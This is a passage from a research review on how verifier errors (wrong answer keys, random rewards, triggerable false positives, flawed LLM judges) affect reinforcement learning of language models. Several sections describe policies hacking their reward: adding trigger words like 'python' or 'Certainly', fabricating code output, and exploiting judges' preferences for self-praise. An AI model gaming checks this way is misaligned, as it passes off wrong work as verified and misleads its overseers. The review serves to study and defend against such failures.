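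The researchers then cleaned the dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all valid answers to each problem, a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong labels with this list, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. In the last sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the judge.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set gave these results:

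- Compared with correct labels, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another set of competition problems.
- Compared with a reward for merely putting an answer in a box, which involves no checking, the wrong labels gave similar or lower accuracy.
- Compared with the untrained model, the policy did better when it had a single attempt at each problem. With several attempts it solved up to 6.1 points fewer.

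The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of noise. Part of the evaluation used AIME 2025 and AMC 2024, which were released after the model, so the model can't have memorized them.

So "destructive" in their title mostly means destructive compared with correct labels. Shao and colleagues' claim that a policy can improve when trained on wrong labels still holds for single attempts after the cleaning. But rewarding the format works at least as well, so the model may have learned little from the wrong labels beyond how to format its answers properly.

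Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made. BIRD is a dataset for translating questions into SQL, the language of database queries, and 372 of the 600 examples they sampled from it contained errors. They corrected these by hand and trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on each version. Models trained on the original labels were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. The experiment didn't include a run without this kind of training data for comparison, but it shows that human errors can also lower accuracy, even in large models.

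### Why the model's own mistakes make a harmful key

A wrong label can mislead a policy only if the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a label active when this happens. If the policy never gives that answer, the label is inactive, all rollouts receive a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

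Take a group of eight in which two rollouts are correct, three share the same wrong answer, and three give other wrong answers. The average advantages depend on the verifier:

| Verifier | Correct rollouts | The three that share a wrong answer | Other wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct key, whole group reversed 40% of the time | +0.35 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
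| Key contains the shared wrong answer | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Key contains an answer that no rollout gives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with rewards reversed in 40% of the groups, the average update moves the model toward correct answers. When the answer key contains the shared wrong answer, the average update keeps moving the model toward that answer instead. As the wrong answer becomes more common, the correct one becomes rarer and harder to recover the next time the question appears.

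Repeating the exercises makes the difference larger. Plesner and colleagues trained on the 374 exercises about 33 times, with the reversals redrawn at random each time. An exercise whose rewards were reversed in one pass was usually judged correctly in the next, whereas an error in the answer key recurs in every pass.

An answer key made of the model's own mistakes consists of active labels. Zhu and Kang found that rewards were on average 149% higher with this key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give those answers. The randomness of its output also fell faster, and its answers became 5% to 24% shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for mistakes it already favors and has little incentive to try other answers.

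Why, then, does a policy survive a key in which half of the labels are wrong? Yang and colleagues found that the questions help one another. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 50% wrong labels and followed the policy's most frequent answer to each question. Early in training, these answers became more accurate on mislabeled questions about as quickly as on correctly labeled ones, because a method learned on one question also applies to others. The mislabeled questions fell behind only later. In their theory, correct answers to mislabeled questions keep gaining ground early in training if the share of wrong labels is below

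ρ*c* = γG*c* / (γG*c* + G*n*)

where G*c* and G*n* are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labeled and mislabeled questions, and γ measures how much learning the correct answer to one question helps with another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. For inactive labels G*n* is 0 and the limit is 100%, since there is nothing to pull the policy the wrong way.

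Inactive labels still make training less effective. Yang and colleagues replaced some of the labels for 800 problems with strings that the model was unlikely to write. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 44.5% with 10% of the labels replaced, but only to 36.1% with 50% replaced. Replacing half the labels in such a small set left the model only 400 problems to learn from.

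Random labels did more damage than this account suggests. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key, the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Most such labels should be inactive, but the policy may have collapsed because it sometimes matched one by chance. A single accepted rollout in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so a few chance matches can have a strong effect when hardly any other question provides a signal.

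### The gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss, regardless of its answer, which makes J zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 over its score before this training, although the theory predicts no systematic change. Correct rewards gave it 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

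Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. GRPO compares each word's current probability with its probability when the rollout was sampled, and clipping limits the update once this ratio leaves a certain range, such as 0.8 to 1.28 in the runs of Plesner and colleagues. With coin-toss rewards, a word is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Plesner and colleagues worked out what remains on average:

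- Inside the range, the upward and downward pushes cancel.
- Above 1.28, clipping removes the upward push and leaves the downward one, so the word becomes less likely again.
- Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward push and leaves the upward one.

A word that already has a probability of 90% can grow by a factor of at most 1.11, so it never reaches the upper limit, and clipping can only raise its probability. A rare word reaches the limit easily. Over many updates, the policy therefore does more of what it already did most often. This helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning and was more often correct when it did. During training with random rewards, the share of its answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90%. When Shao and colleagues switched off clipping, the reliable gains disappeared.

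A second explanation is that the model had seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark published after the model. A model that has memorized a test can improve its score by recalling answers more reliably, without getting better at mathematics. Wu and colleagues therefore generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved the model on these problems, but random rewards did not.

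The two explanations are compatible, since clipping could strengthen both recall and a habit of writing code, but neither is conclusive. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that clipping under random rewards makes a policy's output more predictable, but that this alone isn't enough to improve accuracy. They also argue that random rewards can help on tests the model has not memorized.

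The model's strength before training matters in either case, because training can only amplify good habits the model already has. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces the contrast between Qwen and Llama to their training data. Qwen2.5-Math learned from an additional trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text. After the researchers pretrained Llama further on mathematics, it responded to reinforcement learning much more like Qwen.

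Other experiments give little evidence that uninformative rewards help in general. In Rad and colleagues' Python experiments, training with an uninformative reward (J = 0) gained 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues' runs collapsed when 50% of rewards were flipped. Zhu and Kang's runs collapsed with random labels, but they are not a direct test, because a random label almost never rewards a correct rollout, whereas a coin toss rewards half of them.

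### Which disagreements remain

Researchers have described similar results as robustness or as damage, depending on the baseline they used. The next table puts the random-flip experiments on one scale by dividing each noisy run's gain over the untrained model by the gain from clean training.

| Experiment | J | One random draw affects | Share of the clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Python | 0.7 | one rollout | 73% |
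| Rad and colleagues, Python | 0.3 | one rollout | 23% or 40% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | 0.8 | one rollout | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | 0.4 | the whole group | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | 0.2 | the whole group | 79% |
| Lv and colleagues, MATH-500 | 0.2 | the whole question | 95% |

J alone doesn't predict how much of the gain remains. Errors shared by a group do less harm than separate ones, which explains part of the difference. Training length explains another part, since Lv and colleagues' runs had leveled off, while Rad and colleagues' runs were still improving when training ended. The share of the gain that depends on the verifier also matters. Clean training added 71 points in Lv and colleagues' experiment and about 40 in Plesner and colleagues', and some of each gain came from habits or formatting that a policy can learn without reliable verdicts.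 In Rad and colleagues' experiment, clean training added only 8 points.

The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B at a 30% flip rate has no such explanation. Weak mathematical ability might explain slow learning, but training with a positive J should not make a policy worse. The same model coped with noise when Plesner and colleagues trained it on Python exercises with whole groups reversed. Its best scores were between 0.643 and 0.678, compared with 0.658 for clean training. They ran each noisy setting once, and the final scores were well below the best ones even without noise, so the model may be unstable under this kind of training.

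## Experiments with errors the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers whose mistakes depend on a word, a format or an approximate value. A policy can learn to produce these triggers on every question, whereas random flips and wrong answer keys give it no trigger to reuse on other questions.

### An arithmetic task with built-in flaws

The problems came from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates exercises with known answers. Each problem was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Every training step used new problems, so the policy couldn't memorize answers.

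Egashira and colleagues trained two base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), one Qwen and one OLMo, for 500 steps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with four rollouts per problem. They chose a problem difficulty at which both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. The flawed verifier supplied the training reward, while an exact check of each answer recorded the true reward, which was not used in training.

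Besides random errors, they tested these systematic ones:

- **Format:** the verifier rejects correct answers that contain a certain marker for displaying formulas or, in another run, correct answers that lack it.
- **Near-misses:** the verifier accepts any result within 10% of the correct one or, in another run, within 100%. If the correct result is 79.637, the 10% version accepts anything from 71.7 to 87.6.
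- **Trigger words:** the verifier accepts any rollout that contains "Certainly" or, in another run, "python".

The table shows how often the trained models solved 500 new problems in a single attempt.

| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of incorrect rollouts | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct rollouts | 84.1% | 80.0% |
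| Rejects correct answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts results within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In a delay, the true reward rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising well below that level. In a collapse, it falls to almost zero, so the policy ends up worse than before training.

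The labels are slightly too favorable, since two of OLMo's "delayed" runs still ended 9 and 13.5 points below clean training. Some of the plateaued runs' large gains over the untrained models may come from less random output. The untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes its output less random. With 16 attempts per problem, the OLMo models trained on near-misses solved 68% to 70% of the problems at least once, compared with 76% for the untrained model.

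### Why false negatives only delayed training

When the verifier rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy first dropped the format and then learned the arithmetic. To test the limits of this adaptation, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier reject every answer that a language-detection program classified as English, which at first included almost every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the detector. In both cases, correct answers began to earn rewards and the true reward rose, though after a longer delay than with the format errors.

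A false negative never rewards a wrong answer. If a verifier makes no other mistakes, the policy can increase its reward only by being correct more often or by avoiding whatever causes the rejections. But if the verifier rejects every answer on one subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections. It then gets no learning signal on that subject, and its performance there can at best level off.

### What the policy learned from false positives

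When the verifier accepted near-misses, the policy soon learned to get close to the correct result. By about step 50, the verifier accepted nearly every incorrect rollout. When it accepted every rollout in a group, learning stalled. The policy didn't collapse, because it still had to do roughly the right calculation.

When the word "Certainly" triggered the error, the policy began its answers with it and then worked through the problem, mostly correctly. The word itself did no harm, but once every answer contained it, the verifier no longer rewarded accuracy.

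When the trigger word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code as well as inserting the word, then made up the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic. For the problem above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054.

### Conditional advantage

To measure whether a trigger goes along with good or bad answers, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They compute each rollout's advantage from the true reward and average it over the rollouts that contain the trigger:

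C(t) = (1 / |S*ₜ*|) · Σ A\*(y), summed over all rollouts y in S*ₜ*

Here S*ₜ* is the set of rollouts that contain trigger t, |S*ₜ*| is the number of rollouts in it, and A\*(y) is the advantage that rollout y would get from a perfect verifier.

In the earlier group of eight, the two correct rollouts each have a true advantage of +1.73, and the six incorrect ones each have −0.58. Suppose "Certainly" appears in both correct rollouts and one incorrect one. Its conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.96. If "python" appears in three incorrect rollouts and no correct ones, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

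The researchers then tested whether this number predicts the outcome of training. They sampled 10,240 answers from the untrained model and looked for three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They used about 60 of these phrases as triggers, each in a separate training run of up to 300 steps. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final true reward | Outcome |
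|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | positive | 12.1% | 0.68 | plateau |
| "reason step by" | negative | 12.8% | 0.02 | collapse |
| "add the first" | positive | 5.1% | 0.72 | plateau |
| "let me verify" | negative | 5.9% | 0.89 | close to clean training |

If a trigger is common at the start, the policy learns to use it, and the sign of the conditional advantage determines what happens next. The trigger "To the result" is part of a normal explanation of a sum, so the policy kept calculating. The trigger "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

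A rare trigger can spread or die out. "Add the first" spread because it occurs in good solutions, which training reinforces anyway. "Let me verify" disappeared even though it never received a negative advantage, since the verifier accepted every rollout that contained it.

A likely explanation is that the trigger has to spread before the policy learns to solve the problems, and a rare trigger may not spread in time. The advantage from a wrongly accepted answer shrinks as the policy improves. In a group of eight rollouts, a wrongly accepted one gets an advantage of +1.29 if two of the others are correct, +0.38 if six are, and zero if all seven are. Training also discourages similar answers that lack the exact phrase.

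Two studies examined which flaws in a language-model judge a policy learns to exploit first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge artificial preferences, such as a bonus for self-praise, and trained a policy on two datasets. On each dataset, the policy exploited a preference sooner if the preferred feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 for six of the eight preferences, and the policy never exploited the other two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already had. The policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the policy produced the pattern at the start and how often the judge accepted it. This happened only on hard questions, where a wrongly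 accepted answer has fewer correct ones to compete with.

The initial frequency alone does not predict when exploitation begins, though. According to *SimHack* (2026), the same starting policy can begin exploiting a flaw at very different times if the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the questions changes.

### How a policy can collapse when J is never negative

The "python" verifier accepts every correct rollout, so its TPR is 1 and its J is 1 − FPR, which is never negative. In the theory of random errors, a policy does not systematically get worse under such a verifier, but Qwen fell from 20.6% to 0.6%.

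Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed verifiers that accept every correct answer and some wrong ones. They proved that the reward can rise while correctness falls. This happens when the correct share of accepted answers shrinks by a larger factor than the acceptance rate grows. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of rollouts at first and 90% of those are correct, so 36% of all rollouts are correct. If it later accepts 90% of rollouts but only 20% of those are correct, the reward has more than doubled while the share of correct rollouts has halved to 18%.

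The errors become more common relative to correct answers even though both earn the same reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) attributes this to the parameters that all questions share. A trigger works on every question, so training on any of them makes the model more likely to use it, whereas a correct answer to one problem is usually wrong for the next.

They tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The FPR was the same in every version, but the number of problems with the same accepted wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own accepted error, training reduced this to 2.5%, and 97.4% of all answers were correct. When all problems shared one error, an average of 16% of accepted answers were wrong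 after training, and only 84.0% of all answers were correct, although runs differed widely. When the model had separate parameters for each problem, sharing the error made almost no difference.

This may also explain why wrong entries in an answer key, which each affect only one question, do less damage than the word "python".

### Why a threshold for J or the error rate fails

Egashira and colleagues also made a verifier more accurate and got a worse policy. They halved the interval accepted by the verifier that allows near-misses, keeping only the part above the correct result or only the part below it. If the correct result is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%, the upper half includes results from 79.637 to 87.6, so 75 is rejected. Both halved versions still accept every correct answer and give fewer false positives at the start of training, so their J is higher. Yet the policy did worse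 than with the full interval, especially for OLMo.

The full interval is centered on the correct result, so a policy that aims for that result still gets the reward if it misses slightly. With half an interval, a miss on the wrong side gets no reward, so aiming a few percent to the accepted side of the correct result is safer. Egashira and colleagues conclude that one-sided errors push the policy toward overestimating or underestimating. The FPR eventually rose to almost 100% in both versions, so the final error rates wouldn't distinguish them either.

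Across their other runs, J before training is an equally poor guide:

| Verifier | J before training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects answers in English | close to 0 | delay |
| Accepts a random 50% of incorrect rollouts | 0.5 | 3 to 6 points below clean training |
| Accepts anything with "reason step by" | about 0.85 or higher | collapse |

The value in the last row follows from how often the phrase occurred before training. It was in 12.8% of answers, so even if all of those answers were wrong, the verifier would have accepted only about 15% of the incorrect rollouts.

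Measuring J again during training would show that the policy had found a trigger, but not how much damage to expect. With "Certainly" and with near-misses, the FPR rose to nearly 100% and J fell to about 0, but training only leveled off. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, J can't fall below 0 even when training collapses.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" made the verifier accept wrong answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all, and the result was close to clean training. Correct answers get more reward on average than made-up ones unless the trigger always works, in which case both get the same.

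Combining errors made the outcome even harder to predict. When the verifier accepted "Certainly" but also rejected everything in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped using the word, so its progress was only delayed instead of reaching a plateau. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier.

### How far the results reach

The main pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the starting model can change which outcome an error causes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect. Accepting near-misses caused a plateau in the base models but made this model collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%.

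All of these runs used one kind of arithmetic problem and errors that the researchers designed. A real verifier may have several flaws at once, and its errors may depend on the question as well as the answer. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) also distinguishes designed error categories like these from the errors a verifier makes on ordinary rollouts. Conditional advantage is also limited in practice, because someone has to know the trigger in advance and check a sample of answers with a reliable verifier.

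Some systematic false positives do not spread. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any answer within a certain range of lengths, the policy had trouble producing answers in that range. In most runs, the FPR stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests with natural gaps and found that false positives did not become more common over 800 training steps.

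The main conclusion of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and applied it to the other studies. Several of those studies report that policies exploited real judges, which confirms that triggerable false positives can do serious harm. But the survey's direct comparison of random errors, triggerable false positives and systematic false negatives on the same task comes from Egashira and colleagues' study alone.

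In their survey, Gupta and Joshi also make the result sound more exact than it is by writing that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues do not propose or test such a formula, and it can't be right as stated, because triggers lowered accuracy whether their conditional advantage was positive or negative.

Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment separately supports the survey's conclusion. They varied the FPR and the number of problems that shared an error over the same eightfold range. The number of problems sharing an error explained 43% of the variation in how far training shifted the policy between accepted errors and correct answers, while the FPR explained 12%.

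## Audits of the mistakes verifiers make

Most of the errors in these experiments were artificial. Researchers audit the errors of existing verifiers by running them on a fixed set of answers already known to be right or wrong, without training a model. Rules that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though some are strict.

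### Answer-matching rules

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a rollout, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the answer key. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four of them. Two are configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library: the default, which reads LaTeX, and a version that reads only plain expressions. The third compares strings after tidying them. The fourth, a cascade, compares the text first, then the numerical value with a tolerance of 0.01%, and finally the algebra.

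Xin tested verifiers by altering 4,990 correct answers rather than asking people to judge answers. Some changes, such as adding a period or a line break, can't affect an answer's meaning, so a verifier that rejects the result has produced a false negative. Other changes, such as adding 1 to a number, do alter the meaning, and a verifier that accepts the result has produced a false positive. Xin used 43 kinds of changes, collected 307,420 verdicts, and counted rejections as errors only for kinds of input the verifier supports.

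| Verifier | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation (74%) |

Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. Both versions of Math-Verify accepted one half as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction with a period after it. The cascade failed only by crashing and never rejected a rewrite that it could read. If the training software turns a crash into a reward of 0, the policy gets the same signal as from a rejection, but a crash needs a different fix.

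The cascade was also the only verifier that accepted answers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because 10,001 is within 0.01% of 10,000, and none when the correct answer was smaller. Its overall FPR of 16.0% on these answers is therefore just the share of correct answers in the test set that were that large (206 of 1,287). These errors are a naturally occurring example of the near-miss errors that Egashira and colleagues designed, at the smallest tolerance they tried.

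Models don't produce all of Xin's rewrites equally often, so the acceptance rates in the table are not the TPRs a training run would have. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured rule-based verifiers on real answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, at least 99% of what the three verifiers accepted was correct, and their average TPRs ranged from 86% to 93%. A typical false negative was an answer of 45° when the key had π/4. On general science questions, where answers vary more in form, the TPR fell to between 35% and 58%.

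Math-Verify averaged a TPR of 93% in this test, higher than either configuration reached on Xin's rewrites. Real answers probably contain less stray punctuation than the rewrites, and the configuration may also have differed.

Neither audit counts errors in the answer key. Xin treats every key entry as correct, and GPT-4o only checked whether an answer agreed with the key.

### Unit tests

Researchers estimate how many wrong programs get past a test suite by adding tests and rerunning the accepted programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80-fold, which lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. For MBPP, they report that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that an extended suite rejected.

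The second figure probably overstates the FPR, because added tests can be wrong too. The audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward on the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones. Only 47.6% were actually wrong (95% confidence interval: 36% to 61%). Possible reasons for the other failures include defective tests, inputs the task didn't allow, and timeouts.

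Adding tests to a suite can only make it reject more programs, including correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average false positive rate (the share of wrong programs accepted) from 8.27% to 2.11%. On 134 of 257 problems, they also lowered the share of correct solutions that passed, though that share stayed close to 100% on most problems.

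Some published "false-positive rates" don't measure the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 1.85% because the official judge of the programming site LeetCode rejected four of 216 program repairs that had passed the available tests. That is the share of accepted repairs that were wrong, or 1 minus the precision. The false-positive rate depends on how many wrong repairs the models wrote in total. It would be 1% if they wrote 400 and 50% if they wrote eight.

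Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, in which an automated attacker searched for incorrect repairs that passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure measures the share of tasks a policy could exploit, whereas the FPR measures how often ordinary wrong answers pass.

Verifiers written for one narrow task can do much better. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model had to find counterexamples to false theorems, and each theorem had its own checking program. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the model's answers and agreed with the programs on 99 of their 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. If that mix of verdicts is typical, the TPR is 98%, the FPR is 2.6%, and J is 0.95.

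### Language-model judges

Several studies of judges report both error rates on the same data, which is enough to calculate J. Gupta and Joshi quote Cai and colleagues' measurements of a rule-based verifier and a language model on MATH-500. They also quote a test that compared a judge using rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, with a panel of stronger models. El Mansouri and colleagues measured three reward models, which are trained to score answers.

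| Verifier | Task | FPR | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Rubric judge | medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Rubric judge | science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | grade-school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | grade-school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
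| RM-Mistral-7B | programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

On MATH-500, the language model made more errors of both kinds than the rule. The difference matters most when the policy is weak. If 10% of rollouts are correct, all of the answers the rule accepts are correct, compared with only 22% of those the language model accepts.

AceMath-7B-RM is the clearest exception to the tendency to accept answers, since it rejects almost two fifths of correct ones. Some of these rejections may be due to the cutoff, because a reward model returns a score and someone has to choose the score at which an answer is accepted. The results for all three reward models also depend on how El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong answers. They changed numbers in correct solutions and put bugs into correct programs, and a policy's own mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.

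Besides ordinary mistakes, Huang and colleagues tested judges on responses with no valid answer in them, using 13 kinds of superficial patterns. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict accepted some patterns in up to 77.9% of cases. Two judges trained to output only a verdict almost never accepted them.

The results of such tests vary a lot, even for the same judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of these responses in the test by Huang and colleagues, but 66.8% in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite. The two studies used different patterns, and the prompt that Huang and colleagues gave to untrained judges told them to reject nonsensical answers, which may explain part of the gap. A low acceptance rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

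### Correlated errors within a group

Researchers often assume that a verifier's errors partly average out within a GRPO group, which requires the errors to be independent. Xin's second study, *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, looked for correlations between errors in real rollouts. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 24,998 mathematics questions eight times each, and rule-based verifiers scored the answers.

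The study measures clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ. If errors are no more alike within a group than between groups, ρ is about 0. If every group contains either eight errors or none, ρ is 1. Xin found a ρ of 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.500 to 0.560. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent verdicts that would carry the same information:

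8 / (1 + 7ρ) = 8 / 4.71 = 1.70

Larger groups barely help. At the same correlation ρ, 16 rollouts would count as 1.79 independent verdicts, and no group could count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.89. An audit that estimates an error rate from 800 rollouts on 100 questions is therefore about as precise as one that uses 170 rollouts on 170 different questions.

The correlation depends on the form of the answer. It was close to 0 for answers with units, 0.09 for trailing whitespace, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Whitespace caused many of the failures in Xin's first audit, but these errors tend to affect single rollouts, whereas a verifier that can't parse a square root is likely to fail on every rollout that contains one.

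Differences in difficulty between questions can produce a high correlation (ρ) even when the verdicts are independent, and Xin did not separate this effect from dependence between verdicts. Suppose a policy always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, and the verifier rejects a random half of the correct rollouts and makes no other mistakes. All errors then fall on the solvable questions. The verifier judges each rollout independently, but ρ is 0.33, so eight verdicts would count as only 2.4 independent ones.

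Two people labeled 5,556 of the nearly 200,000 rollouts, but the calculation of ρ doesn't use their labels. The paper also doesn't explain how it determined which of the other verdicts were wrong, so the correlation may partly reflect how the policy's own mistakes cluster.

Clustered errors are not necessarily worse for training than scattered ones. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and the verifier rejects them all, every advantage is zero, as it would be with a perfect verifier. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, errors shared by a whole group did less harm than errors in single rollouts.

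Xin also calculated how the advantages would change if one rule-based verifier replaced another. At most 0.83% of groups had a rollout whose advantage changed sign. In the first audit, by contrast, the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The two studies used different rules, but together they suggest that the choice of rule matters much less for a small model's usual answers than for deliberately varied ones.

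Combining several judges doesn't guarantee independent verdicts either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models judging together provided about as much information as two independent judges.

### Why the measured rates may not hold during training

An audit measures a verifier's errors on a fixed set of answers, but a policy's answers change as it learns. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which can solve questions with more complicated answers. Math-Verify's false negative rate may therefore rise as a policy improves.

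False positives can also become more common, as happened when Egashira and colleagues' models learned to write "Certainly". In training runs by Huang and colleagues, a judge that scored better in the audit after extra training was also easier to exploit. Gupta and Joshi still consider it a hypothesis that verifiers with an answer key generally become less accurate as the policy changes. The main evidence for it comes from a verifier that had no answer key and was not part of a training run.

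Precision can change even if the FPR doesn't. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B as a judge of one model's answers to MATH questions. Its precision was 99.3% on all the answers, but 80% on those that Math-Verify had not accepted. The published figures imply an FPR of roughly 4% in both cases. Precision fell because only 24% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with about 87% of all answers, and because the judge recognized a smaller share of the correct ones, which had unusual formats. Similarly, precision measured on a strong policy will usually overestimate precision on a weak one.

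Moya and colleagues showed that the information available during RLVR is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so watching the reward during training doesn't replace an audit. Someone has to check the correctness of some rollouts separately, and repeating this check during training would show whether the error rates have changed.

An early audit can still help predict what will go wrong. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, took tasks with an exact verifier, weakened the verifier in seven ways, and trained models against each version. They could predict the type of failure from an audit of the weakened verifier and a short pilot run that showed how often its reward reached the maximum. However, they had an exact verifier to compare with, which many tasks lack.

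## Training runs with real verifiers

In training runs with a real verifier, researchers don't choose which mistakes it makes. To measure what such a run achieved, they need a second, more reliable check that isn't used in training. For that check, the main studies here ran unit tests, a larger set of tests, or a stronger language model.

### A small judge and a large one

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on the same Python exercises as in their noise experiments. This time, a language model read each program and predicted whether it would pass each of the three tests, and the program was not run. The judge had 4 billion parameters in one training run and 30 billion in the other. The researchers then ran the real tests on 90 held-out exercises.

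| Source of the training reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 4B judge | 0.704 (step 39) | 0.652 |
| 30B judge | 0.871 (step 179) | 0.869 |
| Executed tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

Training with either judge improved on the untrained model. With the 30B judge, the final score was 1.5 points below the result with executed tests, about the same as the difference between clean runs. With the 4B judge, it was 23 points below. Even the best score in that run was lower than the average best score of 0.817 in the runs where Plesner and colleagues reversed 40% of the groups. Reversing that many left a J of only 0.2.

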